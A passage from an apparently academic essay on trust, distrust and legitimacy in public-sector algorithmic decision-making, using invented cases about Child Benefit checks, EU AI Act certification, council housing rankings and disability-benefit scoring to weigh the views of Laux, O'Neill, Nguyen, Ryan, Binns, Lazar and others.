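The *limited competence of institutions* refers to legal powers, not skill. HMRC could run the match, but another body would make the final judgement on whether it worked. That body would need technical staff about as good as HMRC's, or it would end up deferring to HMRC's. Laux suggests that overseers might compete, and mentions Airbus, which built flight systems that can override the pilot, and Boeing, which let the pilot override the system. The analogy fits benefits poorly because airlines choose which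 aircraft to buy, while a parent cannot choose who audits HMRC.

*Justiciability and accountability* would let Maeve appeal to somebody outside HMRC. Laux also considers making overseers liable for negligence, as doctors already are. For low-paid caseworkers this could easily backfire, because someone who might have to pay for a mistake will ask every family for more documents, mainly to have something on file.

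Laux applies *transparency* to the oversight as well as to the software. HMRC would tell Maeve in its letter that a computer match had prompted the enquiry, whether anybody had looked at her payroll record before writing, and how often such matches had been wrong. It would also tell her if staff had used AI to check the match. Organisations have a motive to advertise a human in the loop who does very little, and people reassured by such an overseer have misplaced their trust.

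Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more than their competence. All of them should help keep overseers honest where they apply, but their effect on competence is uncertain, and rotating auditors may reduce competence.

### How checks can drive out trust

Each of these principles creates work for somebody, and in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures O'Neill warned about its effect on the people who do it. British professionals, she said, had less time for patients, pupils and families because they were busy recording what they did and collecting evidence against possible complaints, including far-fetched ones. She saw the country heading towards "defensive medicine, defensive teaching and defensive policing".

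O'Neill argued that the new controls, which in theory made professionals accountable to the public, in practice made them accountable to regulators, ministries and funders, who chose indicators that were easy to measure. A hospital that could shorten its waiting list fastest by concentrating on certain procedures had a reason to do so even if other patients needed treatment more urgently. Publicity could make people less candid, since a head teacher who expects outsiders to read a report may write a bland one. Similarly, if auditors count how many payroll records staff in a Child Benefit office have opened, a caseworker can open each one, note the time and move on without asking why a woman with a weekly wage in Newry would have emigrated to Spain.

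The damage might also reinforce itself. O'Neill feared that low morale would turn into professional cynicism, which would give the public real grounds for a mistrust that had begun as only a feeling.

O'Neill gives examples and reports what professionals say, but she doesn't measure how much time the professionals lost or what their patients suffered. Most of her examples also involve targets, league tables and central instructions, which are very different from Sztompka's courts and elections. In *A View from Near Abroad* (2005), she distinguishes management, which runs downwards and concerns the main task, from accountability, which runs upwards and is second-order. By this standard, a weekly quota of closed enquiries is management, whatever HMRC calls it, and an appeal before independent judges is accountability. Her criticism therefore affects some of Laux's principles more than others.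 Replacing the auditor every few years takes little of a caseworker's time, but written justifications and published performance figures could take a great deal.

C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* creates a deeper difficulty. To trust someone or something in this sense is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that they will do what you count on them to do. A novice climber may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and may hang from one, but keeps testing it and worrying. An experienced climber relies on the rope just as much but doesn't think about it, which leaves more attention for the rock. Distrust, on this account, is an actively questioning attitude. Nguyen presents unquestioning trust as one of several forms of trust, alongside the kind that depends on commitments.

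A regular benefit is valuable partly because families can trust it in Nguyen's sense. Before the letter came, Maeve didn't think about whether the money would arrive. Suppose HMRC now wrote to her every month to explain the data match, quote its error rate and remind her of her right to challenge it. She would be better able to distrust HMRC, but she might find it harder to stop thinking about whether it would pay.

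Better evidence might not restore lost trust. Nguyen describes losing trust in other drivers after a head-on collision, although it had not changed Nguyen's opinion of the average driver. Maeve may likewise accept that HMRC's checks are more careful now than in 2025 and still look at her bank balance with some dread every payday.

### Keeping the checks in reserve

Sztompka's second paradox answers part of the objection. If institutionalised distrust works best as insurance, most people should be able to ignore it most of the time. An audit can keep HMRC in check even if Maeve never reads the report, and HMRC can wait until it questions her claim to tell her how to appeal, rather than telling her every month.

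Nguyen's account also leaves room for institutionalised distrust. The unquestioning attitude gives way to strong enough contrary evidence, and it concerns particular performances, so a person can keep it while asking general questions. In one example, Esi, a memory researcher, studies how memory fails and worries about her own, but never questions what she remembers having for breakfast. In a benefits system, auditors can ask the general questions while parents take each payment for granted. Trust can also come after a great deal of questioning. One method of training nervous climbers has them jump off and let the rope catch them repeatedly until they are bored. A data match that had passed enough outside tests might deserve similarly unquestioning trust, although parents would have to rely on other people's reports of those tests.

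A dispute does not have to end trust either. In *The Justification of Trust in Conflict*, Rainer Forst (2022) argues that trust can emerge between opponents who justify themselves to each other, contrary to the common assumption that trust and conflict are opposites. If a caseworker explained to Maeve exactly what had gone wrong, and the problem stayed fixed, she might trust HMRC more than a neighbour who had never had to complain would.

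O'Neill would keep accountability, and wants people to place trust with good judgement, which includes refusing it. For this they need claims that they can trace to a source and check, and too much information can make that harder. Maeve could have compared one sentence about a missing return flight with her boarding pass, but the 14 pages of questions she received contained nothing she could check. O'Neill would also leave public bodies some freedom to govern themselves, and would not make their reports wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed. Like Sztompka, she would prefer a few checks with real force to constant supervision.

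Sztompka would have people use checks sparingly, in response to significant breaches, which requires somebody to notice the breaches first. A suspect hit by a custody officer knows about it, but when software leaves an arrest out of an asylum summary, the claimant, the caseworker and the minister may all be unaware of it. The same fault can recur in hundreds of files. A check held in reserve is of little use against such errors unless somebody is constantly looking for them.

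One solution is to measure constantly but punish rarely. Every month HMRC could compare a random sample of 200 flagged cases with payroll records, and reserve formal inquiries for problems the sample revealed. This would avoid much of the harm O'Neill describes, because the sample would test a data match rather than people, who can lose morale and start writing notes to protect themselves. If HMRC also used the sample to grade caseworkers' decisions, they would have the same motives as the doctors and teachers she describes.

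Sparing use of checks also depends on breaches being rare. In autumn 2025 so many families needed a correction from HMRC that heavy use of the checks was clearly right, even though, on Sztompka's account, checks do less for trust when people have to use them often. He offers no rule for when a public body has fixed enough for its critics to reduce their scrutiny.

Laux's overseers would themselves need oversight, and O'Neill's point that somebody has to trust the auditors applies to each new layer. Another layer is worth adding only if outsiders can judge it more easily than the one below. A tribunal that sits in public and gives written reasons probably meets that condition, while a private auditor whose contract forbids publication does not.

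## The view that trustworthy design is enough

Most governments try to establish trust in a system before it makes any decisions. Experts list the qualities that make software trustworthy, developers build and test for them, someone certifies the result, and the government expects trust to follow. On this view, it is enough that a system deserves trust and that people can recognize that it does. A claimant's ability to distrust the system is useful, but it isn't a separate condition of legitimacy.

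### The seven requirements and the OECD framework

The best-known list is the seven requirements in the guidelines that the European Commission's advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, published in 2019. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) breaks them down into smaller factors. For software that scores benefit claims, these are roughly the following.

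| Requirement | What it asks of a benefits system |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Staff can oversee the software, and it respects claimants' rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Scores are accurate and reproducible, the software resists attack, and the office has a fallback if it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | The office protects claimants' data, checks its quality and controls access to it |
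| Transparency | Developers document the system, somebody can explain a score, and people know when they are dealing with a machine |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, and the office asks the people affected for feedback |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The office considers the effects on society, democracy and energy use |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, the office reports harm and admits trade-offs, and people it has wronged get redress |

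Scantamburlo and colleagues classify fairness as a normative principle, and transparency and accountability as normative obligations. They also include redress, so supporters can fairly say that they have not forgotten people who want to complain.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gives governments broader advice in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which describes a framework with three pillars. *Enablers* are what an administration needs to use AI well, such as good data and skilled staff. *Guardrails* are the rules and checks that limit its use of AI. *Engagement* means finding out what the public expects and involving people in decisions, as Belgium did in 2024 when it convened 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI. The OECD also calls for continuous monitoring and avenues for redress. It has a practical motive, since it found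 that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed. Its framework covers the whole administration and doesn't require any system to pass a test, whereas the EU chose to certify individual systems.

### How conformity assessment works

Suppose a company sells the Irish government a classifier that scores families on whether they still live in Ireland and so qualify for child benefit. It scores the family of Aoife, an invented cousin of Maeve's who lives in Dundalk, a few miles south of the border. The EU's AI Act, which applies in Dundalk but not in Newry, treats software used to judge eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

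The Act would not have covered HMRC's 12-week rule even if the United Kingdom had stayed in the EU. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, explain that the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A system can therefore be exempt from certification because it is simple, yet still mistakenly stop payments to thousands of families.

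Aoife's classifier learns from past cases, so the company must prepare for an assessment. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the classifier, and a process for managing risks throughout the classifier's life. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company also writes technical documentation that states, among other things, how accurate the scores are for particular groups, what might go wrong and how staff can oversee the classifier.

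For benefits, the company next assesses the classifier through a procedure called *internal control*. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies that its quality system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own documentation to judge whether the classifier does too. It also verifies that its design process and post-release monitoring plan match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it declares that the classifier conforms and adds the CE mark. The European Commission's *Article 43* confirms that no outside assessor takes part. The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the classifier, but not for changes that it planned and documented the first time.

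The procedure can be stricter for biometric systems, such as face recognition. Unless the company has fully applied official technical standards, it must bring in a *notified body*, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, and continues to monitor the quality system. If the police or an asylum authority will use the biometric system, a public regulator does this job. The Commission can extend outside assessment to benefits and the other high-risk uses, but it must consider how well internal control is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

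These are the procedures the EU adopted in 2024, before it amended the Act, including Article 43, in July 2026. The high-risk rules for benefits, policing and asylum will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

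### The case for checking before release

Aoife cannot inspect the classifier herself. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit was treated unfairly. Ho and Caals defend the law as a division of labour in which developers, regulators and users each do part of the work of finding out whether a system is sound. Nobody, including Aoife, has time to investigate everything they depend on.

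We already trust medicines and aircraft in this way. Few patients read the clinical trials of the medicines they take, and few passengers could judge the design of a wing. It would be strange to call them gullible for relying on regulators who made the manufacturer prove its claims.

Checking beforehand also prevents harm that a later challenge can only repair. Suppose the classifier would wrongly stop payments to 2,000 families in its first year, and one in ten would appeal and win. Those 200 families would get their money back after some weeks without it. If a test before release led the company to remove half the errors, 1,000 families would never lose a payment, including many who would not have appealed. The early payroll check in HMRC's pilot had a similar benefit.

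Some evidence suggests that careful preparation can win acceptance. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026) describes an Australian government department whose AI system was widely accepted, and identifies six approaches that supported trust in it. One is rigorous development and testing, but others include "radical honesty", seeking diverse input and leaving officials discretion over decisions, so the department's conduct seems to have mattered at least as much as its software. Acceptance also shows only that people saw the system as legitimate, and whether such measures generally raise trust is a question for experiments and surveys.

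The comparison with medicines works less well for Aoife's classifier than for some other AI. A drug company cannot approve its own drug, but the Act lets the classifier's maker assess the classifier. AI in regulated products, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery, goes through the procedures for those products, which can involve outside assessors. People's trust in medicines also rests partly on what happens after approval, when doctors and patients report side effects and regulators withdraw drugs that turn out to be dangerous.

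### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues offer the design view a precise account of when trust is well placed. They start with the idea of a *contract*, which they take from Hawley and Tallant. A contract is an explicit or implicit commitment about what a system will do, such as "it will not flag families who live here". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

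A person's trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If doctors trust a diagnostic program because its screen looks professional, their trust is unwarranted even if the program is accurate, since they would have trusted a bad program with the same screen. Distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want people to distrust a system that cannot keep a relevant contract.

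They propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how trustworthy the system is, and measuring trust again. Suppose parents rate their trust in the classifier at 7 out of 10. Researchers then make the classifier worse, so that it flags 20% of honest families instead of 2%, and ask again after parents have had some experience of it. If the rating stays at 7, the parents' trust did not depend on how good the classifier was, whereas a drop to 3 would mean that much of it did.

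Doing this to real families on purpose would be wrong, but HMRC came close to it by accident when it moved the payroll check. As far as anyone can tell, parents' trust did not change until the letters arrived.

Certification is supposed to make the response faster. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* trust, which comes from understanding a system's reasoning and finding it sensible, from *extrinsic* trust, which comes from the system's results. Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in how somebody evaluated the system. Aoife's trust in the CE mark would be extrinsic, and it would be warranted only if the company would have withheld the mark from a worse classifier. If every classifier gets the mark, it is no better a reason for trust than the professional-looking screen.

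The test cases must also resemble the real ones. People in Dundalk sometimes fly home through Belfast, which is in another country. If the classifier uses flight records and the company tests it on families from Cork, in the far south, it may get excellent results and then treat Aoife much as HMRC treated Maeve.

### Acceptable risk

The best-known objection to the EU's scheme is that it wrongly treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) make this objection to the draft Act in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. The draft banned systems with unacceptable risks and required the risks that remained in high-risk systems to be acceptable. Deciding what is acceptable is a value judgement, which the draft left mostly to developers and other experts. The company might decide that wrongly flagging 2% of honest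 families is acceptable for the sake of catching fraud, and Aoife, who may be among that 2%, has no part in the decision.

They also object to treating trustworthiness as settled when a system is released. In their view, the people responsible have to establish and maintain the trustworthiness of both the software and the institution that uses it, through repeated checks, communication and accountability. HMRC's experience supports them, since a certificate for the computer match alone could have remained valid after staff moved the payroll check.

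Ho and Caals reply that the Act does not equate the two ideas. They read it as using acceptable risk to create an environment in which trust makes sense. Regulators oversee the CE mark, independent scientists can alert them to new dangers, and developers must keep reviewing risks for as long as a system is in use. During the negotiations, the Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted to consider what was reasonably acceptable. A paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute concludes that the Parliament's approach fits the aim of trustworthy AI better, at a proportionate burden. No public service is free of risk, and a standard that nobody can meet would do little to help Aoife decide which systems to trust.

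The reply answers the complaint about timing fairly well, at least for the software. It is less convincing about who decides, since for benefits the company still makes the first judgement and no outsider has to confirm it. A low risk of failure also differs from a commitment. Aoife can learn from an acceptable error rate how often the classifier will be wrong about families like hers, but she also needs to know whether the department will answer for the mistake if it is wrong about her own. A careful assessor could count slow repayment as part of the risk, but would still be estimating the department's behaviour, which the company does not control.

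### Distrusting the certifier

If Aoife trusts the classifier because somebody certified it, she needs reasons to trust the certifier. Bareis (2024) complains in *The trustification of AI* that the EU's scheme never defines trust and that users will "simply have to trust providers and third-parties". Bareis calls this slightly circular, since AI counts as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it.

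Notified bodies would be more independent than the company, but Laux and colleagues point out that they charge fees and that developers can usually choose among them, so a strict body may lose work to a lenient one. The law requires notified bodies to be impartial but does not remove the incentive to be lenient. Public authorities face a different conflict of interest, because the state both regulates AI and uses it.

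The ability to distrust matters even in aviation, a field known for certification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Regulators in China and Europe were able to ground the aircraft before the American regulator did because they had the authority to disregard its certificate. Their decisions made passengers outside the United States safer.

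Defenders can answer that this is a reason to improve certifiers, through public funding, random assignment and penalties for careless approval. Laux and colleagues partly agree. They think people may reasonably see a developer's willingness to face outside review as a sign of trustworthiness, and they want impartial intermediaries to do the checking that individuals cannot. But they add that being able to hold developers to account does not justify trust unless somebody actually does it.

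A certificate could also cover the ability to distrust. The expert group's list already includes auditability and redress, and an assessor could test them as thoroughly as accuracy. For example, the assessor could submit 100 decisions with known mistakes to the department's appeals process and record how many it corrected and how quickly. Correcting 95 within a week would be much stronger evidence of redress than publishing a complaints address.

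The AI Act's assessment is poorly suited to such a test, because the company that certifies the classifier doesn't employ the people who hear appeals. The Act separately gives individuals some rights to complain and to get an explanation. An assessor of the whole public service could run the test, but the design view would then be very close to the account that requires both conditions.

Even that certificate could be wrong, or go out of date when the department replaces its appeals staff. Aoife's appeal might be the first sign of the problem, so someone with the power to suspend the certificate would have to look at what she found.

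## The view that trust is the wrong standard for machines

Governments that certify software as trustworthy assume that people can trust software. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only human beings can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces this objection through the philosophy of trust. Other critics say that the state owes people a justification for its decisions, whether or not they come to trust it. If people cannot trust a classifier, the department that uses it has to offer them something else, and reasons for its decisions are the obvious candidate.

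### The category mistake

A category mistake is applying a word to the wrong kind of thing, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues in effect that people who call AI trustworthy make this mistake.

1. To trust someone, you must expect them to act out of goodwill towards you, or because of a commitment for which they are answerable. Otherwise you are only relying on them.
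2. Software has no goodwill, and it cannot be answerable for what it does.
3. So you can rely on software, but you cannot trust it.

Some theorists would reject the first premise, because they think trust is just a rational prediction that someone will do what you need. Ryan agrees that people can be confident in software, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes, but denies that this amounts to trust. An employer might treat his female staff properly only because he fears the law. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they don't trust him, and if he lapsed they would be disappointed but not betrayed.

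An example from Herman Tavani supports the second premise. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur will not go through a red light when his wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. He would feel let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no alternative.

Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which does one limited kind of task. The language model that summarizes asylum interviews is more versatile, and could write an apology for leaving out an arrest. But no tribunal can order it to pay compensation, and a claimant who wants somebody to answer for the omission still has to turn to the Home Office. The second premise therefore seems to hold for the systems public bodies use now, though it may not hold for every future system. Freiman reports that Margit Sutrop, a critic of "trustworthy AI", accepts that people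 could trust an AI that was sufficiently like a human being.

The distinction matters in practice because it affects who is blamed when a system fails. Freiman warns that people who trust software will blame the software itself, so those who designed, bought and maintained it escape scrutiny. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame the makers of a system that learns, because the makers cannot fully control what it does. Ryan answers that a company is responsible for the safety of its products however independently they behave. If carmakers could blame the car for a crash, they would have less reason to test their cars.

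Ryan wants people to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Freiman agrees with much of the criticism but expects officials and investors to keep saying "trustworthy", and thinks correcting them would waste scholars' time.

One could object that Nguyen's climber trusts a rope, and that many people say they trust their car. Ryan's first premise is partly a decision about how to use a word, and climbers could keep using it their way with little harm. Claimants need the distinction more, because when a classifier wrongly stops Aoife's payment, somebody owes her money and an explanation, and she needs to know who. Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it can keep a "contract", but the company or the department made that commitment, so they are the only ones Aoife can hold to it.

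### Reasons that everyone could accept

The claim about justification starts from what it means to be accountable. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, says that a body is accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. This raises the question of what should count as adequate. His argument is:

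1. A body that uses software to make decisions about people owes them a justification.
2. Every such system depends on assumptions about evidence and fairness that reasonable people can dispute.
3. If the body may judge its justification by its own standards alone, accountability becomes a ritual. If each person may judge it by hers alone, somebody will reject even the best system.
4. So the justification must appeal to standards that all reasonable people could accept.

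Political philosophers call this requirement *public reason*. In an example from David Estlund, even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, the state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. The doctrine might be true, but people who reasonably reject it would be governed by other people's beliefs.

HMRC's data match depended on the assumptions that a missing return flight suggests emigration and that HMRC could fairly stop payments before asking questions. Maeve could accept that the state shouldn't pay Child Benefit to people who have left the country, but she could reasonably reject losing her payment because of a flight record when HMRC already had her wages on file. HMRC's temporary workers could not check payroll records, which explains the decision but is hardly a reason families could accept for losing their income. Public reason is useful here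 because it tests the rule as well as the decision about Maeve.

Binns points out that the same standard limits what people can complain about. Suppose landlords used to favour members of one religion, and a new scoring system removes the bias. Members of that religion will find it harder to rent a home, but they cannot defend their old advantage with reasons that everybody else could accept.

A critic might say that none of this is necessary where a democratic parliament has already outlawed discrimination and other abuses. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop. If a public body has to state what its software is for and what it must not do, it may discover that it is about to break the law.

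Binns does not list the shared standards, and philosophers disagree about what they would be. Widely shared beliefs can also be unjust. In a country where most people think that benefit claimants are probably cheats, a harsh fraud model might seem reasonable to the public. A defender can answer that the test is what people could accept as equals, not what most of them believe. That answer is right in principle, but much would still depend on arguments about who is being reasonable.

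### Duties of explanation

A public body can sometimes justify a decision that it made in a terrible way. Suppose HMRC chose families by lottery and happened to stop the payments of one that really had emigrated. It could justify the result, since the family was not eligible, but an honest explanation of how it got there would cause an outcry. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, therefore argues that people who govern others must use their power for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to use it. Showing that a decision was correct addresses only the ends. Lazar's argument is:

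1. Power to govern is legitimate only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the people's authorization.
2. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they do.
3. Nobody can find this out unless those in power can explain how they make decisions.
4. So public bodies that govern with software owe the community explanations.

The second premise, which Lazar calls the *publicity requirement*, is surprising, because most facts don't depend on whether anybody can discover them. Lazar defends it by imagining a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables secretly and at random, and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders you to pick up some litter you didn't drop. You can't distinguish the constable from any other stranger giving orders, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables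 authority. The example is convincing about authority, which depends partly on other people being able to recognize it. Destroying the records of a careful procedure doesn't obviously make the procedure careless, though it does prevent anyone from holding officials to it.

Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations first to the whole political community, not only to the person concerned. In the lottery example, the family that emigrated may have no complaint, but everyone else does, because HMRC was misusing power it held on their behalf. The community mostly needs to understand the system rather than each decision. It needs to know what rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would alter the result, and who made the important choices. It doesn't need to know the mathematics inside the model.

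A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that we would still have good reason to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator, and that medicine is an unusually favourable case. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients usually have good reasons to trust their doctors, whose interests match theirs. By contrast, if a judge keeps a defendant in custody because of a risk score, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released.

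Another objection is that explanations help people cheat. DWP could raise this objection about its model for Universal Credit advances, whose design it withholds. Lazar accepts that some secrecy may be necessary and suggests that officials could explain such systems in private to elected representatives.

That solution still depends on trust. If DWP explains its model to a committee of MPs in private, a claimant has to rely on the MPs to understand it and to object if something is wrong. They have a commitment to her and could betray it, so she needs reasons to trust them. Lazar's answer about medicine also treats well-placed trust as one of the things that make a lack of explanation tolerable. Duties to explain can greatly reduce the need for trust, but they can't eliminate it unless every citizen has time to study every system.

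### What exactly people trust

The usual reply to Ryan is that people trust a public body together with its software. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, propose that researchers study the software together with the administrative practices around it and the regulations that permit and limit its use. Similarly, *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes relying on a technology from trusting its supplier. The argument that legitimacy requires both reasons to trust and the ability to distrust has always concerned more than software. Scantamburlo and colleagues want machine decisions to take place "within a system that incorporates normative obligations", and only people and institutions can have obligations.

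Ryan can accept most of this. Ryan objects to trusting the technology, not the organizations that use it, and one example is an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without blaming any particular member of staff. The remaining disagreement is whether the software also deserves trust as one part of the whole. Lahusen and colleagues sometimes write as if it does, calling the algorithm the "main bearer of trustworthiness". Ryan seems right here, because the software has no commitments of its own.

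An invented example shows why it matters what people are trusting. For 20 years, staff at Elmport council have decided fairly which homeless families to house first, and tribunals have rarely overruled them. The council then buys a program that ranks families by urgency and starts using it without testing it on any past cases. Residents continue to trust the council.

Their trust is now misplaced. The 20-year record is evidence about the staff's decisions, but it is little evidence about rankings by a program the staff did not write. Laux's article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes that a new AI system can change how trustworthy an institution seems. In Elmport it has changed how trustworthy the council is, and nobody has noticed. Somebody who considered only the program would see no reason to rely on it, but would miss that the council has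 done something wrong. The council had committed to taking care over these families, and it broke that commitment when it skipped the test. Even if the program ranks them perfectly, the council was lucky, and residents who trusted it to be careful were mistaken.

The council's managers also made a mistake about reliance when they believed a salesman. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, point out that policymakers may trust automation too much while distrusting citizens, and that researchers know very little about either attitude. A survey of Elmport's residents would not reveal the managers' mistake.

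Highmere council, by contrast, has hidden files from families and ignored tribunal rulings, and hardly anyone there trusts it. It buys a similar program, but independent researchers first test the program on 2,000 of Highmere's old cases. The program agrees with a panel of experienced housing officers in 95% of them, and the council installs it correctly.

Residents now have a good reason to rely on the ranking, but not to trust Highmere to use it properly. Officials could enter false information, skip a family at the top of the list, or refuse to correct an error. Metzinger warned that good AI would make an untrustworthy government's unethical conduct more effective. An accurate list of the neediest families, for example, would help a council that wanted to drive them out. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* cites the view that people can trust and distrust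 the same body in different respects. In Highmere, residents might rely on the council's arithmetic but distrust its willingness to obey a tribunal.

Some residents may welcome the program because they distrust the officials. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites research by Molina and Sundar showing that distrust of other people can sometimes increase trust in AI, and recommends that researchers distinguish whom or what people trust. The residents' distrust of officials is a good reason to welcome the program only if it actually takes decisions away from them. An outside inspector who compared the rankings with the families actually housed, and could force the council to explain and correct any differences, would help residents more than another two points of accuracy.

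### What remains of the dispute

If the public body is the object of trust, the category-mistake argument affects only how the first condition, reasons to trust, should be described. People need reasons to rely on the software and reasons to trust the institution responsible for it. Tests can give them reasons to rely on the software, but their reasons to trust the institution also depend on how it has behaved, especially after its mistakes.

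The justification view does not replace the ability to distrust. Binns's definition of accountability includes sanctions, and Lazar counts accountability and the power to challenge decisions among the conditions of legitimate procedure. The condition that people have reasons to trust also does not require them to feel trust. The disagreement is over whether good enough explanations would make reasons to trust unnecessary. People would still need reasons to trust as long as most of them depend on others to read the explanations. But Binns does add a standard for judging a challenge to a rule, which is whether the public body can defend the rule with reasons that everyone could accept.

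Whether a state can be legitimate while most people distrust it depends on the kind of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses the word to mean perceived legitimacy, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if the public did not recognize its authority. But people can distrust an institution without rejecting its authority. Maeve may expect HMRC to let her down again and still think that only HMRC has the right to run Child Benefit.

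Justified legitimacy can survive widespread distrust more easily. Lazar's publicity requirement is met if competent citizens can find out whether officials are governing them properly, even if they never find out or don't believe it. If Highmere appointed new managers, obeyed the tribunal for three years and published the inspector's findings, residents who remembered the hidden files might still distrust it. Their distrust would be understandable, but it wouldn't by itself make the council's decisions illegitimate. Similarly, Elmport's popularity doesn't excuse its untested program.

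Distrust can still be evidence. If residents study Highmere's explanations and cannot tell whether it is treating them fairly, the explanations have probably failed, but if nobody has read them, the distrust is little evidence of their quality. Residents can also vote the councillors out. On Lazar's view, that would end the councillors' authority however well they had governed, because the right to govern comes from democratic authorization. Unless that happens, Highmere could become steadily more legitimate for years before anybody in the town trusted it, since Lazar thinks legitimacy comes in degrees.

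## The view that distrust can be the right response

Residents may distrust a reformed council for years because they remember what it used to do. Some scholars go further and hold that people can be right to distrust a public system even when it meets every technical requirement. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people will and should trust any system that meets a list of requirements. They define *healthy distrust* as a careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting, where that setting makes the stance appropriate. The stance is partly reasoned and partly felt, and may begin as a sense that something isn't right.

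Paaßen and colleagues' main example is a program that estimates a person's risk of future illnesses, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Customers would probably distrust the program even if independent agencies had certified it, and Paaßen and colleagues think they could be right to. The objection is to how the insurer uses the score, since few patients would mind a doctor using the same score to decide whom to screen early.

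### A certified score at a welfare agency

Maeve's brother Declan, also invented, injured his spine and lives on a disability benefit. Suppose the agency that pays him buys a similar program to estimate how likely each claimant is to recover, and cuts the benefit of anyone with a high score. Outside testers have found that the program is accurate, equally accurate for men and women, and properly documented.

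The agency has a conflict of interest, because it saves money whenever the program predicts a recovery. It could save more without changing the program, by lowering the score at which it cuts a benefit. Paaßen and colleagues say that the insurer's motive to overcharge is a reason to distrust it, even if it never overcharges. That seems right as long as we treat a motive as evidence and not as proof. Declan's distrust could be reasonable and still turn out to be mistaken.

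An American programme has a sharper conflict of interest because private companies earn money when they deny requests for care. Since January 2026, patients in six states who have traditional Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. The companies review these requests and may use AI to do so. According to the *WISeR payment methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the fee for a denied claim depends on what Medicare would otherwise have paid, adjusted for the company's accuracy and timeliness. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports two safeguards: a clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its fee if the patient wins on appeal.

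Losing the fee when a patient wins on appeal does little to discourage wrongful denials. If a company earns $500 for a denial and nothing for an approval, a wrongful denial that is overturned leaves it no worse off than if it had approved the request. Only the quality adjustment gives it a financial reason to avoid wrongful denials. Between January and March, the agency wrote to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Hanson notes that the letters do not prove that patients lost necessary care, but patients can have good reason to distrust the arrangement without that proof.

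According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), officials may also neglect errors that harm a disfavoured group if they expect other groups to have more influence on their performance reviews. For example, a program might be wrong about 10% of homeowners and 10% of tenants, but its errors might mostly be overpayments for the homeowners and wrongly stopped payments for the tenants. A tenant who saw only the overall error rates would not know this.

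Declan can't see how the program scores him. On its own, this is more a reason to suspend judgement than to distrust, since he has no evidence either way. It matters more when combined with the agency's conflict of interest, because he can't check whether the agency is putting its own interests first.

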